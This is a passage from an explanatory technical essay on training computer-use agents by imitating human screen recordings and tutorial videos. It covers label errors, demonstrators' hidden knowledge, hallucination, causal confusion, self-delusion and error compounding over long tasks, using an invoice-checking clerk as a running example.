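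An agent trained only on human demonstrations completed 9.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified. An agent trained first on video and then on the same demonstrations completed 14.1% when allowed 20 steps and 15.8% when allowed 50. The agent without video training did not improve with the extra steps. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents learn from long videos to persist and recover from errors. The evidence for that is thin, because the 50-step result comes from a single run and the three 20-step runs ranged from 13.6% to 14.7%. The evidence that video training helps overall is much stronger, and the completion rate rose with the amount of video, from 9.3% with none to 13.3% with half and about 15.7% with all of it.

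In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained their labeller without human recordings. A program visited live web pages, clicked, scrolled and typed common English words, and saved the screen before and after each of roughly 600,000 actions. The labeller takes only two consecutive screenshots as input, so it couldn't connect a copy with a much later paste. They used it to turn 53,125 YouTube tutorials, covering 69 applications, into one trajectory each.

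Their most useful experiment kept the videos the same and changed the labels. A rival method, TongUI, labels videos by prompting an existing computer-use agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. On a test set of automated web actions, the new labeller got 91.7% of actions completely right and TongUI 72.3%. Song and colleagues then trained agents on each set of labels:

| Agent and benchmark | No video training | TongUI labels | Watch and Learn labels |
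|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

An agent that could already use a computer did worse when trained on badly labelled video than when trained without video. The accuracy test gives the new labeller an advantage, because the labeller was trained on the same kind of automated web actions, but the agents' scores on ordinary desktop tasks also suggest that its labels are better.

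The trajectories also helped models that had no further training and were only given three relevant examples before each task. OpenAI's o3 completed 21.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks without examples, and the same share when the examples contained only video frames. Adding the inferred actions raised this to 23.0%, and adding reasons written by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 24.3%. Each increase amounts to only four or five tasks.

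### Labelling by general models

Later in 2026, some groups stopped training specialised labelling models because general models had become good enough. Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro in *Video2GUI* to infer the actions, tasks and reasons from about 300,000 hours of YouTube tutorials, which produced 12.7 million trajectories. They checked 200 actions by hand and found the details correct in over 95% of them. Five graduate students from outside the project rated samples for accuracy, diversity and relevance, and gave the new data 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for VideoAgentTrek's data.

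The number of tasks completed grew much less than the amount of data. Xiong and colleagues' agent completed 12.3% of OSWorld tasks, up from 10.4%, or about seven more tasks, although on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it rose from 23.3% to 31.9%. Both comparisons added training on video before the same supervised training, so the difference is again due to imitation.

*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) describes the newest of these projects. It uses GPT-5.5 to infer the actions and group them into tasks with plans. Much of the work is removing clues that an agent would not have in use. Tutorial makers often mark the button they are about to press with a red box or an arrow, and a model trained on such frames can learn to look for the mark. T2T rejects videos with many of these marks and, as OpenCUA does, looks for an earlier frame in which the pointer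 is away from the target.

Training on T2T's data raised a model's score on AgentNetBench, OpenCUA's test of single actions, from 63.6% to 65.2%. The model got much better at double-clicks, but its score on keyboard shortcuts fell from 26.7% to 16.7%, based on only 30 examples. Xie and colleagues have not tested the agent on live tasks, and they checked the labels mainly with automated methods.

Two other projects from July 2026 use video differently. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026), the agent itself practises inferring past actions before it trains on trajectories. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes an agent that first learns from video without action labels, by treating a later frame as the goal of what came before. It then learns which controls to use from a smaller set of recordings that include actions. In recordings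 from an accounts department, the later frame might show "Payment sent", and it would look the same whether or not the clerk had checked the purchase order.

Standard Intelligence has kept to its original method. SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026) reported the new funding in April, and the company's *A Brief Fundraising Update* forecasts that training on video will lead to superhuman performance on general computer tasks.

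### When the labels are wrong

An agent trained on inferred labels has no means of telling a person's action from a labeller's mistake. Suppose the person takes action b in situation s with probability π(b|s), and the labeller writes down a with probability C(a|b, s) when the person did b. The policy with the lowest cloning loss is then

q(a|s) = Σ_b π(b|s) C(a|b, s),

which equals the person's policy only if the labeller's mistakes cancel out or never happen.

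The pattern of mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a clerk always presses Enter to confirm a supplier's details. If the labeller identifies the keypress correctly 70% of the time and its errors are spread over many other actions, Enter is still the most probable action, so the agent can choose it. If the labeller instead labels the keypress "wait" 90% of the time, the agent learns to wait, and adding more videos with the same mistake won't help.

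Models that label the actions in screen video make systematic errors. In a test on held-out recordings, VideoAgentTrek's detector found 76% of clicks but only 8% of key presses. Reviewers judged 65.8% of 500 labelled actions from YouTube videos to be right, but they accepted any action that would plausibly have caused the change on screen, whether or not it was what the person did. The detector also finds only about 70% of the actions in such videos, so if the two rates are independent, fewer than half of a person's actions end up in the data with the right details. Song and colleagues' labeller omits keyboard shortcuts altogether, because the automated web sessions used to train it rarely captured any.

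Only the comparison with TongUI has measured the effect of such errors on finished tasks. They may also explain FDM-1's slow progress in typing, but the company did not isolate the cause. Weak labels do not always produce a weak skill, however. After video training, VideoAgentTrek's agent improved from 48.4% to 56.2% on keyboard shortcuts in AgentNetBench.

The model's score for ending a task at the right moment fell from 58.8% to 23.7%, probably because the action labels from video include no "finished" command, whereas OpenCUA's program adds one to every recording. T2T also adds one, and its agent's score for stopping rose from zero to 21.7%.

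Nobody has measured whether labelling errors fall more heavily on checks than on other steps, but this seems likely because labellers depend on visible changes. T2T locates actions where part of the screen changes most, and Song and colleagues discarded training examples in which fewer than 50 pixels changed, apart from deliberate waits. A clerk who compares two documents already on screen changes nothing on it, so a labeller can miss the comparison, just as OpenCUA's recorder does. T2T does capture some pauses, as about 3.7% of the actions it extracts are waits.

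### When the purpose is a guess

OpenCUA's demonstrators wrote down what they were trying to do, even if Claude later revised it. A YouTube video usually comes with only a title and some narration. When Song and colleagues' system looks up an example for an agent, it uses the video's title as the task. For the two newest collections, Gemini and GPT-5.5 write the tasks from recordings that show how the work turned out. A model given a video of someone paying an invoice will probably describe the task as paying an invoice, though the person may have set out to check whether it was due.

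It is unknown how often these guesses are right. The raters in Xiong and colleagues' study judged whether the actions were correct and the tasks realistic, but they had no access to the people in the videos.

In a narrated video, unlike in OpenCUA's silent recordings, the presenter may explain why a step matters or warn viewers what happens if they skip it. VideoAgentTrek instructs GPT-5 to treat speech as a weak hint and to prefer the pictures where the two conflict. That rule makes sense when the presenter is talking about something else, but it could cause GPT-5 to miss the purpose of a check that is hard to see.

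### What people choose to publish

Of the videos Lu and colleagues downloaded, 69.6% were tutorials, judging by their titles and descriptions. They had searched for tutorials, so this figure doesn't describe the internet as a whole. Xiong and colleagues scored videos for clear instruction and kept about 4 million of 20 million candidates.

The selection probably removes much of the footage an assistant would need to learn what to do when work goes wrong. A presenter who clicks the wrong menu can cut the mistake before publishing, and few people would post a tutorial about an invoice they never resolved. This is an inference, because none of these projects counted mistakes or recoveries in its videos. FDM-1's collection may be less affected, since the company mentions coding livestreams and video game playthroughs among the available material, and a livestream shows errors as they happen.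 The company has not published a breakdown of the 11 million hours.

Tutorials also teach how to use a program more often than how a particular employer wants work done. A video about accounting software can show where to enter a purchase order number, and an agent that learns this will be better at using the software. But YouTube is unlikely to have a particular department's rule that nobody pays an invoice without a matching purchase order, or the real invoices the department applies it to.

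## What a recording leaves out: the demonstrator's knowledge and the causes of their actions

Recordings of a department's own clerks capture the local rules and real invoices that tutorials lack, but not what the clerks know about particular suppliers. A model can therefore fit the recordings perfectly and still fail to check invoices that need checking.

### A perfect fit to the wrong behaviour

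Suppose 30% of invoices come from suppliers the clerk knows. The clerk pays these without a check and matches all the others to a purchase order. Suppose too that nothing on the screen separates the two groups. The model has only the screen, s, to go on, so the policy with the lowest cloning loss averages over what the clerk might have known:

π(skip | s) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The clone skips as many checks as the clerk did, but it picks the invoices at random. Out of 1,000 invoices, the expected numbers are:

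| | Clerk | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, not checked | 300 | 90 |
| Known supplier, checked | 0 | 210 |
| Unfamiliar supplier, checked | 700 | 490 |
| Unfamiliar supplier, not checked | 0 | 210 |

The clerk and the clone each check 700 invoices. The clerk checks every unfamiliar one, but 21% of all the clone's invoices are unfamiliar and go unchecked. A manager who compared only their checking rates would find nothing wrong.

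More recordings would not help. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, split an imitator's loss into a part that better training can remove and a part that it can't. Let T be the teacher's probabilities in a particular case, T̄ their average over all cases that look the same to the student, and p the student's own probabilities. Then

E KL(T ‖ p) = E KL(T ‖ T̄) + E KL(T̄ ‖ p),

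where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E is the average over cases. Training can bring the last term to zero. The term before it, which Dai and colleagues call the observation residual, stays the same until the student gets more information. In the invoice example it is 0.61 nats for the decision whether to check. A clerk who skipped 30% of checks out of carelessness would leave a clone with the same loss, so the loss doesn't reveal whether there was any knowledge to miss.

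The result also depends on how the model chooses its actions. If it always takes the most probable one, it checks every invoice, which follows the written rule but includes 300 checks that the clerk would have skipped. But if 60% of invoices came from suppliers the clerk knew, the same model would check nothing, and 400 unfamiliar invoices in every 1,000 would go through unchecked.

Real invoices carry the supplier's name, so with enough recordings a clone could learn which suppliers the clerk lets through. The calculation then applies only to suppliers that appear too rarely for the clone to learn how the clerk treats them. An employer could also show the missing knowledge on the screen, for example as a count of past orders, both during recording and when the clone is in use. Explanations that another model writes from the recording can't supply that knowledge.

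The other option is to change what the demonstrator does. *RAIL* (2026) describes an artificial teacher whose training discourages it from relying on information that its student lacks. In one test, only the teacher received the location of a target corner. After training, the teacher's internal state at the start revealed the right corner 25.4% of the time, about chance level for four corners. In two of the test environments, the student did exactly as well as the teacher. An office could similarly ask its clerks to check every supplier while being recorded, but the clone would never learn the shortcut, even where it is sensible.

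### Demonstrators who know more than the model

Leo Gao argued in 2021 that this averaging makes cloned models miscalibrated, meaning that they act with more or less confidence than their knowledge justifies. Someone who knows a fact states it without looking it up. A model that copies this behaviour will state facts just as readily, including facts it doesn't know. If h stands for what the demonstrator knew, the clone's policy is

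π(a | s) = Σ_h P(h | s) π(a | s, h).

Drawing an action from this policy gives the same result as guessing h and then acting as if the guess were an observation. The invoice clone in effect guesses at random whether it knows the supplier, then acts as confidently as the clerk did. Users get no warning, because a guess and a known fact lead to the same behaviour. Gao's argument also applies in reverse, since a demonstrator who knows less than the model teaches it not to use its own knowledge, for instance by looking up things it already knows.

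In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the related conjecture that teaching a model new facts encourages it to invent answers. They cite Gao and several others for this conjecture. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, factual questions, using ten different prompts for each, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

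The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. According to a regression, accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the best-known test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% once it had fitted all its training data.

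Stopping early prevented most of the damage, as did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half the training facts unknown and training stopped early, the model trained on the original answers answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all the questions, it gave fewer right answers (36% instead of 43%) but far fewer wrong ones (22% instead of 57%), so an accounts department would probably prefer it.

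These results support Gao less than they first appear to, because much of the damage was to facts the model already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause of that damage in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a model up to a million invented facts, each placing a made-up location in a real country. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Both kinds make the model assert something it did not know, so if copied overconfidence were the cause, both should do similar harm. A million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on previously known facts by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4.

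The main cause therefore appears to be interference, in which learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about similar places, such as Milan. In a test on real facts, Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented this interference by penalising the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned the new facts.

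Kaplan and colleagues counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Gao's argument concerns questions the model could never answer, which other experiments test more directly. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its training data. Changing those training answers, for instance to "I don't know", changes how the model responds to unfamiliar questions in general.

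Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, worked with answers that volunteers had written for an open dataset, so their experiment involves human demonstrators. They split each answer into separate claims and quizzed the untrained model on every claim that required knowledge. The model, Qwen3-4B, could not reliably recall about a fifth of them. Another model then rewrote the answers without those claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left. Two models trained on the original and the rewritten answers each faced 500 questions about assorted subjects and 500 requests for a biography:

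| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assorted subjects: claims with support | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Assorted subjects: refusals | 2 | 55 |
| Biographies: claims with support | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 252 |

In the biographies, supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. Some of that improvement comes from the refusals in the new training data, which the model could imitate. Even so, the original answers had evidently trained the model to write biographies of people it had little information about.

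Dai and colleagues' experiments come closest to a full test of Gao's prediction, though the demonstrator is a teacher model. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the part of a picture that contains the answer to a question, and the student receives the whole picture. The relevant part makes up about 68% of the teacher's visual input but only 1.1% of the student's. After training with any of four published methods, students agreed with false claims about pictures 14 to 28 points more often than before.

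The students also used the zoom tool on only 7% to 59% of questions, while the original model used it on every one. They could still find the right spot when forced to zoom, so they had not lost the ability. Their teacher did not need to zoom, just as a clerk who knows the supplier does not need to open the purchase order.

To address this, Dai and colleagues reward the student for zooming in on the right region and train it to zoom more often on questions it gets wrong without zooming. The student averaged 82.2% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for one of the earlier methods, and kept 87% of its zooming. It still learned what to answer by imitation, but the teacher's behaviour contained no examples of looking, so the student learned where to look by reinforcement learning.

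None of these experiments tests the other half of Gao's argument, about demonstrators who know less than the model. That half may matter more now, since current models know more than most annotators about most subjects. The experiments also used fairly small models, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect is in the largest assistants.

### Hallucination without a better-informed demonstrator

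Models would invent facts even if no demonstrator taught them to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to pretraining and to the way developers grade models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has read. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

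Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess has a better expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score 0. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − 9(1 − p) points for answering, which is positive only when p is above 0.9.

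This account and Gao's are compatible. Becker and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning answers, and the share of false claims fell, so demonstrations add to the problem. But 44% of the claims in the new model's biographies were still unsupported. The new training answers contained mostly what the model could already recall, so they are unlikely to have caused all of these unsupported claims, which suggests that many originated in pretraining.

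The two accounts seem to disagree about calibration because they use the word in different senses. Kalai and colleagues describe models just after pretraining as well calibrated, meaning that the models' probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The invoice clone is perfectly calibrated in this sense, because it gives skipping a probability of 0.3 and the clerk skips 30% of checks. It is miscalibrated in Gao's sense, because it skips checks without any grounds for doing so.

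Gao expected reinforcement learning to help because a model that is too confident or too cautious loses reward. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that this works only if a wrong answer scores lower than an admission of ignorance.

### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

A clone can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for more than one picture, so the light predicts braking very well, and the model can learn to brake when the light is on. But on the road the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for the pedestrian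 instead. A mouse pointer already resting on the Approve button is the same kind of cue.

To test this, they trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of five tasks, a mix of simple control problems and video games. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the video games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But when they had to act, the networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network that saw the number had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played the game.

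They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other model. It also averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, though these numbers varied a lot between runs. A trainer who chose between the two models by their loss on held-out recordings would have picked the worse driver.

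The remedy is to change the inputs and see which ones the demonstrator responds to. An accounts department could show the clerk the same invoice twice, once with the banner "Last action: paid" and once without it. If the clerk does the same thing both times, the banner is not a cause of the clerk's actions, however well it predicts them. In the notation of causal inference, ordinary cloning learns p(a | s), the probability of each action a given the screen contents s in the recordings, whereas the trainer wants p(a | do(s)), the probability of a when someone else sets s.

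With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, too many to train a model for each. De Haan's team instead trained one network while hiding randomly chosen inputs from it, so that it learned to act on any subset. To choose between subsets, they either ran the network on the task with different inputs hidden and kept the subset that earned the most reward, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differed most from one subset to another.

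Testing by reward found the right causes in the two simple control tasks within tens of attempts. It also removed the handicap in two of the three video games and reduced it in the third. Asking an expert worked in the control tasks but not in the video games. Both methods require inputs that can be separated, and de Haan and colleagues validated them only in simple artificial settings. Testing by reward is also no longer pure imitation, because it uses reward as well as demonstrations.

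Later correction methods need less trial and error. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with models that repeat the demonstrator's previous action. Because this false cue is known in advance, recordings alone are enough to correct the model. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) identifies misleading inputs by varying the situation in which a task starts. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to steer the model towards what mattered to them. In an office, gaze data would also capture people comparing documents, which OpenCUA's recorder misses.

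The problem persists in current robotics. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call it "a standing hazard" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and note that nobody has shown that a fix for one false cue works for another. They also report a dissenting view that the real cause is distribution shift, which occurs because the model's own actions change the situations it encounters.

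Guo and colleagues control a robot with a large, fixed model and train a small model to correct it, using the moments when a human operator takes over. The small model's target is the operator's action minus the large model's planned action. If the small model receives the planned action as an input, it can learn to subtract that action exactly, and it then has to learn the operator's whole movement from a few examples. They avoid this by withholding the planned action from the small model. With their full method and two hours of human data, the success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

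Withholding inputs from a model is riskier in procedural work. Hiding past actions would stop the model from merely repeating them, but it could also hide whether anyone had opened the purchase order. OpenCUA's agents worked better when their input included earlier screens.

### Treating its own actions as evidence

A model can be right to learn from past actions and still be misled by them. In the recordings, a skipped check proves that the clerk knew the supplier, because all 300 of the clerk's unchecked invoices came from known suppliers. Only 90 of the clone's 300 unchecked invoices did. If the clone then acts as the clerk would after skipping a check, it treats all 300 invoices as coming from trusted suppliers, and might accept a change of bank details without calling the supplier.

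Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and explain it with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is, θ, always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but never receives θ. When it has to choose, it picks either box with probability ½. Suppose it picks box 1 and then applies what it learned from the expert:

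P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2. This reasoning is correct for the expert's choices, which depended on where the prize was. The model's own choice did not, so it should count as an intervention:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

The mistake compounds over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert they modelled picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitator picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But the imitator also counts its own choice as evidence, which multiplies those odds by six,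 so they double despite the loss.

In two of three simulated runs, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. In one, it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When Ortega and colleagues treated past choices as interventions, the imitator ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs. These runs illustrate the mechanism, but three are too few to estimate reliably how often it occurs.

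*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model could treat its own guess as evidence. A model asked about a research paper guesses that the author is called Maxwell. The name is then part of the text it is continuing, and in its training data people who named an author usually knew who it was. The model therefore treats Maxwell as the author from then on. An assistant that writes its reasons before it acts could make the same mistake if it wrote that a supplier was familiar and then treated that as established.

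Ortega and colleagues propose fixing this by letting the model act while an expert who has the hidden information says what they would have done instead. Training uses the expert's answer, but the task continues from the model's own action, so the model learns that its actions carry no information about θ. This can't be done with recordings alone. If the model opens a purchase order that the clerk skipped, the recording doesn't contain what happens next, and a recording of another invoice may involve a supplier about whom the clerk knew something different. They considered learning from recordings alone an open problem that more data would not solve. But they expect the effect to be negligible where the observations largely reveal the hidden information, as a supplier's order history might.

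Expert answers correct the delusion but don't supply the missing knowledge. In the experiments in *RAIL*, advice from a better-informed teacher on the student's own attempts helped, but the teacher still chose different actions in situations that looked identical to the student. The slot machine player can make up for the missing knowledge because it learns something about the machine from each pull. An invoice clone usually learns nothing from paying a bill, since payments for forged and genuine invoices go through in the same way.

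Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results also removes the delusion. The same retraining corrects a related error, which arises when a model learns from the successful runs of people who mostly played badly. They illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always win after doing so. If the model repeatedly retrains on its own wins, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

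Retraining works here because the game provides accurate feedback about who won. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on its own unchecked text will confirm its delusions. An accounts department would make the same mistake if it retrained its clone on every payment that went through without first finding out which invoices were forged.

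## How small errors grow over a long task

Even a clone that never treats its own guesses as evidence will sometimes choose a wrong action. That action changes the screen, possibly to one that never appeared in the demonstrations.

Suppose the accounts department buys from two suppliers with similar names, Harland Ltd and Harland & Sons. The clerk always picks the right one, and the clone does so 99% of the time. When the clone picks the wrong one, the form fills in the wrong bank details and lists the wrong purchase orders. The next step is to select the order quoted on the invoice, but that order isn't listed. Since the clerk never made this mistake, the recordings don't show this screen or how to recover by going back and changing the supplier. The clone might instead select another order for a similar amount, which leads to a screen even less like the recorded ones.

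Training minimises the clone's average loss over the situations that the demonstrator's actions lead to, but in use the clone meets the situations that its own actions lead to. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the model meets in use. A software update can cause it, but the clone's own errors also cause it, even if nothing else in the office changes.

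*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple linear model that learned to steer in a racing game from recordings of a person driving. The model predicted the steering from the picture on the screen, and when it drove, it failed three or four times a lap. Its errors on held-out recordings were close to its training errors, so it was not overfitting, and even a very large set of recordings did not fix the problem. The failures almost disappeared when the model was trained on the same number of examples taken from situations it had reached itself. A linear model was therefore not too simple for the task, and most of the failures were due to distribution shift.

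### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose each of the T steps has a loss between 0 (nothing went wrong) and 1 (the step was wasted). Let ε_t be the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator at step t in a situation the demonstrator produced, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the task.

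Until its first error, the clone does what the demonstrator would have done, so it adds no cost. The probability that the first error has happened by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t. In the worst case, the clone wastes that step and every later one. Adding up the steps gives

extra cost ≤ Σ_t (ε₁ + … + ε_t) = Σ_i (T − i + 1) ε_i ≤ εT².

The factor T − i + 1 is the number of steps left when the error happens, so earlier errors do more damage.

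With ε = 1% and T = 50, the bound is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25 wasted steps. That is higher than the true worst case for a constant error rate, because the last part of the derivation treats every error as if it happened at the first step. If the clone never recovers from its first error, the expected number of steps at or after that error is

Σ_t (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 10.9, for t from 1 to 50.

If each error costs only its own step, the expected number is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Most real tasks probably fall somewhere in between. The table adds a case in which a clone that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each later step:

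| Steps in the task | Runs without any error | Steps wasted, no recovery | Steps wasted, 10% chance of recovery per step | Steps wasted, each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 61% | 10.9 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 37.2 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 13% | 114.3 | 17.4 | 2.0 |

Doubling the task from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the waste by 3.4 without recovery, but by only 2.2 with a 10% chance of recovery. With even a poor ability to recover, the waste in a long task grows roughly in proportion to the task's length.

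*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on how much a clone's errors can add to the total cost of a task. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the clone's error rate is ε in the situations that its own actions lead to, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. For example, u is small for opening the wrong menu, which the clerk can close with one click, but large for paying the wrong company, because getting the money back may take weeks.

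The theorem's condition is hard to meet, since plain cloning controls the error rate only in situations the demonstrator encountered. The clone, and not just the clerk, has to be able to recover from an error, and recordings of flawless work don't teach it how. This is why methods such as DAgger train on situations the learner itself encounters.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example that resembles how a language model writes. A model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output. For a 1% error rate in training and a sequence of 50 items, their formula gives 9.4 expected mistakes rather than 0.5.

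Bagnell suggests reading the T in these bounds as the length of time one mistake can keep causing trouble, which need not be the whole working day. If 50 steps consist of five separate invoices, and each starts from a clean form, errors without recovery waste about 2.7 steps instead of 10.9. An employer could therefore limit the damage by splitting work into short, independent jobs, though this would not correct a wrong payment on any one invoice.

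### A bound without the horizon

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra proved a result that appears to contradict the quadratic bound. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it. If a trainer fits a policy to n recorded trajectories with the log loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²_H(P_clone, P_demonstrator) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

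Each P is a probability distribution over trajectories, which are complete runs of the task. D²_H is the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they never overlap. Π is the policy class, the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. δ is the chance that the recordings are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The bound does not include the horizon T.

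It drops out because the sum of log π(a|s) over the steps of a recording is the log of the product of those probabilities. That product is the policy's contribution to the probability of the whole recording, and the other factors, which describe how the software responds, are the same for every policy. So when the trainer minimises the log loss over the individual steps, they also find the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable. A longer task gives the clone more chances to go wrong, but each recording of it also contains more evidence about what the demonstrator does.

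The result is strongest for a deterministic demonstrator, who always takes the same action in the same situation. The right-hand side then also limits the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. With a million candidate policies, δ = 5% and 10,000 recordings, that probability is at most 0.34%, whether a run takes 50 steps or 500. If the reward for a whole run lies between 0 and R, the expected loss of reward is at most 0.34% of R. For a demonstrator whose actions vary at random, the upper limit on the expected loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. When the expert's feedback is noisy, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* argues for having the expert respond to the learner's own runs.

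Several assumptions keep T out of the result:

- The total reward for a run has to stay below R however long the run is. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, instead allow up to one unit of reward per step, and the same reasoning then gives a loss that grows in proportion to T.
- The policy class must not get larger as tasks get longer. This holds if one policy handles every step, but not if each step needs its own separately learned rule.
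- The class has to contain the demonstrator's policy.

The bound also gives no useful numbers for a large neural network. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. If each setting counts as a policy, the bound is uninformative without tens of billions of recordings. The result explains how error depends on the length of a task, but an employer can't use it to work out how many invoices to record.

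The two bounds agree once the error rate per step, ε, is allowed to depend on T. Ross and Bagnell take ε as given and bound the number of wasted steps that result, whereas Foster and colleagues take the number of recordings as given, and ε follows from that. Suppose a clone departs from the demonstrator in 1% of 50-step runs. Then ε is about 0.02%, and the quadratic bound gives 0.0002 × 2,500 = 0.5 wasted steps, or 1% of the task. If the same number of recordings, each 500 steps long, again produced a clone that departs in 1% of runs, ε would be ten times lower and the bound would still be 1% of the task.

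A clone with a per-step error rate (ε) of 1% goes wrong in 39% of 50-step runs. Under the assumptions of the 2024 result, more recordings should lower ε. If ε stays at 1% however many recordings the trainer adds, at least one of those assumptions probably doesn't hold.

### When no available model can match the demonstrator

The assumption most likely to fail is that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. It fails when the clerk relies on knowledge that isn't on the screen, or when a small model learns from a much stronger one. Statisticians call this misspecification, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that it makes the error depend on the length of the task again.

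An invented example with two candidate models shows how. In 999 of 1,000 runs, the clerk works from electronic invoices. In the remaining one, the clerk works from a paper invoice and does everything differently. Model A copies the electronic runs perfectly but gives each action in the paper run a probability of only 0.01. Model B gives every recorded action, in both kinds of run, a probability of 0.996. For runs of 50 steps, the comparison is:

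| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per run | 0.23 nats | 0.20 nats |
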